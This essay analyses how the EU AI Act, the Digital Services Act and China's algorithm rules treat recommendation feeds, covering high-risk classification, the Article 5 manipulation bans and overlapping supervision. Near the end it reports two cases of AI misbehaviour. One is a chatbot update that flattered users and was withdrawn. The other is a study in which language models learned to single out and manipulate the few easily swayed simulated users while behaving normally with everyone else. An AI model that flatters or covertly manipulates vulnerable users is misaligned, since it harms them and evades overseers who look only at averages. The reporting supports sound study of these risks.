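The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include, among their examples of high-risk systems, an online platform that ranks self-employed people for customers who need a job done. A plumber who finds work through such a platform would be protected. It is less clear whether she would also be protected when she earns money from repair videos on YouTube, because YouTube ranks her videos and its viewers aren't hiring her. None of the employment examples concerns video makers. A footnote on tenders suggests that a system can avoid the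 high-risk classification if it evaluates proposals without in effect selecting the person behind them.

A platform that scored creators themselves, and used the scores to set their pay or suspend their accounts, would look more like the guidelines' examples involving ride-hailing drivers and online tutors. But the feed would then be high-risk because of its effect on creators' livelihoods, so regulators would have little reason to start with its effect on viewers' sleep.

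The draft also doesn't treat a general recommender as high-risk just because it affects political opinions. AI counts as high-risk on this ground only if it is intended to influence how people vote. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking shifted users' political attitudes, but under this test the ranking would be high-risk only if X had intended it to influence votes. The high-risk list does include AI that targets political advertisements and AI that targets job advertisements on social media. In the same feed, a high-risk system could therefore choose a candidate's advertisement while a recommender without high-risk duties chooses a post praising that candidate.

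Profiling people doesn't make a feed a listed system either. A company can exempt a listed system that performs only a minor task, such as sorting files, unless the system profiles people. This profiling rule has no effect on systems that aren't listed. Nannini, in *From Categorical to Contextual*, sees a "profiling paradox" here, partly because the law equates processing data about people with influencing their behaviour.

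### When the Act would ban a feed

A feed that isn't high-risk can still be an AI system. The Act's definition covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. X's ranking model fits because it has learned from past engagement how to score a new post. A chronological feed follows a rule that a programmer wrote, so it would normally fall outside the definition.

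Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including for manipulation. The Commission published guidelines on the manipulation ban that month. To apply the ban to a feed that keeps a young woman watching until two in the morning, a regulator would have to establish four things besides the use of AI.

1. The feed uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The guidelines regard personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have control. But they accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone intending it, which is close to what Russell suspects of feeds.
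2. These techniques appreciably impair her ability to make an informed decision, and she makes one that she wouldn't otherwise have made. Staying for another hour might be such a decision. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, but someone who gives in to temptation may still know perfectly well what she is choosing.
3. The harm is significant, or reasonably likely to be. The guidelines consider its severity, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the person is. One late night wouldn't be enough, though months of lost sleep could be.
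4. The harm results from the distorted behaviour. If she was already sleeping badly, the regulator would need evidence that the feed made it worse.

One of the guidelines' examples of a system unlikely to cause significant harm is a music service that matches songs to a listener's mood and avoids playing too many depressing ones. In its November findings, the Commission alleges that TikTok's feed does nearly the opposite.

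A second ban would be easier to apply to feeds that children use. It covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, even if it uses no manipulative technique. The guidelines give the example of a game that studies each child's behaviour and hands out unpredictable, personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. Similarly, a video feed mixes good clips with dull ones in an order the viewer can't predict. A regulator would still have to show that the feed distorts children's behaviour and is likely to do them significant harm. Ordinary tiredness and loneliness aren't on the list of vulnerabilities, so this ban would help few adults.

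No authority appears to have publicly applied either ban to a feed, and the Commission's findings against TikTok rest on the Digital Services Act. Fines for a banned practice are higher than under that Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. But a ban is hard to use against gradual harm, because a company whose feed falls just short of the banned conduct has no duty under Article 5 to measure or reduce the harm.

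### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 without adding feeds to the high-risk list. The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems embedded in products start on 2 August 2028 (Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*). Even if the Parliament's 2023 position on feeds had been adopted, its requirements would still not apply today.

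They might not have applied immediately in 2027 either. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use on the starting date until their design changes significantly. Replacing an old recommender with a transformer, as X did, would probably count as a significant change, but adjusting the weight given to replies might not.

Slaughter and May describe a new ban on "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments also put the AI Office, part of the Commission, in charge of AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. Since the Commission already supervises these companies under the Digital Services Act, the industry's earlier warning about conflicting enforcers is now much weaker. The industry still complains about duplication, and CCIA Europe's *Response to the European Commission’s Digital Fitness Check Consultation*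 (2026) objects to overlapping compliance processes "for identical risks across laws".

### The two sets of duties compared

The table compares what a company would owe for a high-risk system with what very large platforms already owe.

| | High-risk system under the AI Act | Very large platform under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The AI system | The whole service, including its design and use |
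| Who is covered | Companies of any size with a listed system | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Timing | Before release, then throughout the system's life | Every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact |
| Testing | Against measures and thresholds set in advance | No set measures or thresholds |
| Documentation | A technical file, kept for ten years | Risk assessments and supporting documents, kept for at least three years |
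| Human oversight | Trained people who can override or stop the system | An independent compliance team, but nobody has to oversee the ranking itself |
| Audit | For most listed uses, the provider checks its own system | An independent audit every year |
| Serious incidents | Report to an authority, usually within 15 days | No general duty to report harm to users |
| Outside researchers | No right to data | Vetted researchers can request data |
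| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The most useful addition would be testing against thresholds set in advance. TikTok rated its remaining risk from repeated exposure as "medium" without saying what number would have made it "high". Under the AI Act, TikTok would have had to choose a measure and a limit before releasing the feed.

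A company whose feed was classified as AI would choose accuracy tests to suit the system's intended purpose, which it could describe as showing people videos they will watch. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that a girl will finish each of 100 diet videos, and she finishes 90. The model is well calibrated and could pass an accuracy test while she becomes ill. People who regard feeds as misaligned AI object to systems that predict viewing accurately while the viewer is harmed, so the classification would help them only if regulators or technical standards also specified which outcomes a company must test.

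The rules on data could also help, because they require a company with a high-risk system to examine its training data for biases likely to affect people's health. A company that runs a feed might have to ask whether the videos teenagers finish after midnight are good evidence of what they want, and perhaps give those viewings less weight.

To provide human oversight, a company could authorize a small team to switch all minors to a time-ordered feed if a self-harm trend began to spread, and it could rehearse the switch in advance. Incident reports would also suit this kind of emergency.

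The AI Act could still work for feeds that change often. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a company can make planned changes, such as adjusting weights within a tested range, without one if it described them in its original technical documentation.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act would overlap most in risk assessment, because both would require a platform to identify, reduce and keep monitoring risks to health and fundamental rights. The AI Act lets companies combine this work with assessments required by other EU laws. Under one of its recitals, companies with general-purpose models embedded in very large platforms are presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties if they follow the Digital Services Act, unless new systemic risks emerge. For feeds, the Parliament had instead envisaged in 2023 that work under the AI Act would help companies comply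 with the Digital Services Act.

In other respects, the Digital Services Act is stricter. It requires independent audits, lets researchers request internal data and allows fines of a higher percentage of turnover. It also covers features that don't need AI, such as a simple autoplay switch or a notification sent at a fixed hour. A company subject only to the high-risk duties could improve its ranking model and leave those features unchanged.

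The Parliament's amendment would have covered only companies already under the Digital Services Act's heaviest duties. Listing every feed that uses AI as high-risk would have covered more companies, but also a hobby forum that uses a small model to sort posts for 5,000 members. If legislators mainly want thresholds and incident reports for the largest feeds, they could add both to the Digital Services Act without changing what counts as high-risk AI.

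### China's rules for recommendation algorithms

China made recommendation algorithms a legal category of their own in March 2022, more than a year before the Parliament's vote. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with three other government bodies. The rules cover systems that personalise, rank, filter or generate content, as well as systems that dispatch workers such as food couriers, so they avoid some of the distinctions EU law draws between feeds, job platforms and generative AI.

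Companies must regularly review their algorithms and must not build models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must give users an easy way to turn off personalised recommendations, or an option that doesn't target their characteristics. Separate provisions protect minors, older people, workers and shoppers.

Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of their algorithms, including a self-assessment, within ten working days of launching. In August 2022 the regulator published a first list of 30 filed algorithms, from companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. The published entries describe in general terms what each algorithm does, without details comparable to the weights that X has released.

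Fines under the rules range only from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about €1,200 to €12,000), although other Chinese laws allow heavier penalties. The authorities have relied more on campaigns than on fines. In one campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, they told platforms to inspect their own systems for addictive recommendations, narrow "information cocoons", manipulated trending lists, unfair treatment of couriers and price discrimination. Platforms announced changes, but the public results don't show whether compulsive use fell.

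The sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied ran on a large Chinese video platform in the spring of 2022, about two months after the rules took effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the rules prompted the campaign. But a filing and a ban on inducing addiction aren't enough, because neither would have revealed that the reminders backfired.

The Chinese rules also require platforms to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". A government that can inspect a ranking formula for addictive effects can use the same power to hide criticism of itself. A democratic legislature could copy the filing system without the political duties, but it would need to limit what officials may ask companies to change.

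### Feeds that use language models

Feeds are becoming harder to distinguish technically from other AI. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to use a language model in a recommender. The language model can turn posts and users into lists of numbers for another model to compare, produce text that helps with the ranking, or choose the recommendations itself.

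Language models have tendencies that a feed trained only on clicks wouldn't have. Herlihy and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, cite research in which a conversational recommender suggested cheaper restaurants when given names associated with Black Americans. Language models may also favour items that appeared often in their training data, and rank text written by AI above text written by people. The Pinterest researchers also warn of a harm they call sanitisation, which can occur when a user's request conflicts with the model's built-in tendencies. A model trained to be cautious might, for instance, answer a search for pictures about grief with a page of cheerful advice on self-care.

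In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, and OpenAI released Sora, an app with a similar feed that users could steer in ordinary language. A conventional recommender can only choose among existing videos. A system that also generates videos could try a hundred versions of a clip and keep whichever holds a particular viewer longest. The video generator and the ranking model would then be parts of one system with one target, so it would make little sense for the law to examine only the ranking.

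Chatbots are becoming more like feeds. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that small A/B tests had suggested people liked the new version, although some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. The company had chosen a version that pleased people in the short term, much as a social network does when it keeps the ranking that wins an engagement test.

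Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more serious version of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. An average across all users would barely reveal the manipulation, just as it can hide a feed's effect on a vulnerable minority. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often real chatbots do this.

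### Whether like harms receive like duties

A sixteen-year-old who stays up until two on a school night loses the same sleep whether she is watching TikTok or talking to an AI companion. TikTok should have assessed the risk of compulsive use, taken measures against it, and had an independent auditor check its work. The companion's provider has to make clear that she is talking to a machine and comply with the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act. But if the companion isn't part of a large platform and has no high-risk purpose, its provider has no equivalent duty to look for compulsive use.

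Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. But an AI companion can run on a smaller model, and the model's developer may know nothing about how late a particular company's customers stay up.

Some of the difference is justified because a feed selects what millions of people read about an election and affects what creators produce, while a companion usually talks to one person at a time. But this does not justify treating sleep loss or dependence differently. If anything, a companion that stores a user's worries may hold her attention more easily than a feed that records only which videos she finished.

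The KIDS Act proposal would narrow the gap for minors by imposing design duties on both kinds of service, but it would divide their supervision. Galissaire explains that Article 34 assigns social networks, video-sharing services, gaming platforms and app stores to the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act, and AI companions and general chatbots to those that enforce the AI Act. She notes that this avoids creating new institutions but makes coordination more important, because several laws may apply to the same product or feature. The proposal calls on the Commission and member states to coordinate.

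Problems could arise when an app contains both a feed and a companion, each with its own supervisor. Suppose teenagers spend an average of 40 minutes a night on the feed and 20 with the companion. After an order from the feed's supervisor, the company cuts feed time to 25 minutes, but its notifications now invite users to chat, and time with the companion rises to 40. The feed's supervisor sees use fall by more than a third, and the companion's supervisor sees a product becoming popular. Total time on the app has risen from 60 minutes to 65, keeping the teenagers awake five minutes longer.

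The Commission could notice this on the largest platforms, because it enforces the Digital Services Act and contains the AI Office. With a smaller app, two national authorities might each hold half the figures. The authorities could require the company to report night-time use for the whole app as well as for each feature, and share the results with each other.

For adults, the proposed Digital Fairness Act mostly avoids this division. Its off switch would cover both endless scrolling and an AI system that simulates a relationship to prolong use, because consumer law applies to what a company does to keep customers using its product. A regulator wouldn't first have to decide whether the product was a feed or a chatbot.
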